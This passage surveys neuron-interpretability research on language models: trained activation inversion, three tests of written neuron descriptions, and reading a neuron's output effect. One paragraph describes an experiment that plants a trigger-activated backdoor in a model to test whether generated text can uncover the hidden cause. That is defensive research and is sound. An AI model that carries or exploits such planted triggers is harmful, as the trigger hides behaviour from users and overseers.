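A newer approach trains a language model to write the activating text. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) gave the model a direction in another model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They rewarded it for writing text whose activations point in that direction. The reward has no term for fluency, but training started from an ordinary language model, which acts as a learned prior over text.

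The texts were about as fluent as ordinary writing. For directions taken from real passages, the best of 64 texts had a similarity of 0.87 to the target, compared with 0.60 for the best match among 10 million tokens of web text. The token search methods GCG and EPO scored lower than the trained model and took 82 and 280 times as much computing time, respectively.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues then compared constructed and natural text as explanations. They took 512 features from a sparse autoencoder and wrote eight texts for each. For 89% of the features, at least one text activated the feature, and for about 30%, at least one activated it more strongly than anything in the 10 million tokens. But when a language model wrote descriptions from the constructed texts, they fitted only 38% of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on natural passages.

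The descriptions based on constructed text were also better at ruling out passages that did not activate the feature. They were specific but too narrow, probably because the constructed texts were so similar. Choosing the most varied texts did not fully correct this. Optimised text has the same weakness as an optimised image that shows only one facet of a unit.

In one experiment, the researchers planted a known cause by training small additions to the model that respond only to a chosen trigger. They then asked for text that would activate the direction that detects the trigger. When the trigger was a topic such as Norway, 69% of the generated texts named it, compared with 49% of passages from the corpus search. When it was a three-digit code, 0% of the generated texts and 5% of the passages named it. These percentages somewhat overstate the method's success, because the researchers tried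 both the direction and its opposite and kept whichever worked better. Counting both, 35% of the generated texts named the topic. Planting a cause and checking whether a method finds it is still a particularly clear test, and the trained model appears to miss codes.

### Testing descriptions at Goodfire

Tigges and colleagues test written descriptions of neurons in all three of these ways: against real text, against the neuron's exact activations, and by constructing new text. Their study, a companion to Cammarata's essay, uses the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents run experiments on a neuron and write a short description, and another model makes predictions from the description alone.

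| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | Restores 73% of what a simulation could restore after removing the neuron |
| Input synthesis | Write text that activates the neuron | Higher activations than in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The detection test is the easiest to pass. Random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a neuron, so a description can be too broad and still separate the two. For example, one of the neurons responds to Colorado. The description "American states" would probably do well against random text, but it would fail against passages about Utah. Including closely related passages like these would make the test stricter.

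Simulation requires more detail. Earlier versions of this test measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations. EleutherAI, a research group, warns that this favours broad descriptions. If a neuron responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. Tigges and colleagues instead remove the neuron, substitute the predicted activations and measure how much of the model's lost performance returns. This gives more weight to errors that affect the model. But the 73% applies only to strong activations.

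Input synthesis is the most direct test of a cause because it changes the input. If a description mentions only something that accompanies the cause, text written from it should often fail to activate the neuron. The test is imperfect because a model writing about Colorado will probably also mention mountains, Denver and skiing, any of which could be the cause. Activations higher than any found in 10 billion tokens are also unusual by definition. The result shows that the descriptions lead to effective inputs, but the other two tests are needed to show whether they fit ordinary text.

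Joshi and colleagues point out that a description's success in predicting a neuron's activations on new text is associational evidence and does not establish what the neuron does in the model. They also note that automatic scores can be high even for random structure, so scores need to be compared with those for random directions.

To justify their emphasis on strong activations, Tigges and colleagues turned off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested, which increased the model's average prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this left one group of neurons untouched. Counting that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If the same selection rule were applied to all of them, keeping 12% would give the same increase in error.

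In the same check on 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% for the smallest model to 21.5% for the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even with good descriptions of individual neurons, researchers may therefore still have hundreds of thousands to consider for a single token.

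### What a neuron adds to the output

All of these tests except simulation concern what makes a neuron fire, but a complete description must also include the effect of its firing. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* acknowledged this limit in an early automatic method for explaining neurons. A neuron that activates on full stops might help the model begin the next word with a capital letter, but a list of texts with full stops would not reveal this.

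A neuron's effect is relatively easy to read in a language model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the input changes only how much of w the neuron adds. Researchers can translate w into the tokens it makes more likely, then switch the neuron off to check whether the model's prediction changes.

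The "John" neuron shows why this is useful. It promotes that name in prompts about both a password cracker and a Gospel writer, but the description of its inputs left the name out. Shone and Dunlap report that the gate, the part of the neuron that lets its signal through, is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w. A search limited to the highest positive activations would miss the inputs that open the gate.

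The output also suggests that the neuron may fire whenever the preceding text makes "John" a likely next word, whatever the topic. A researcher could test this with questions about other Johns, then change a few words so that the answer becomes "Paul". If the neuron stopped firing after the change, that would support this hypothesis, which was not obvious from the topics or wording of the original examples.

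Shone and Dunlap tested other effects by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to different layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a single neuron can have a readable effect without being necessary for the answer, because other neurons also contribute to the answer.

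The researchers also chose neurons based on both their inputs and outputs and tested them on practical tasks. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output lists to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods.
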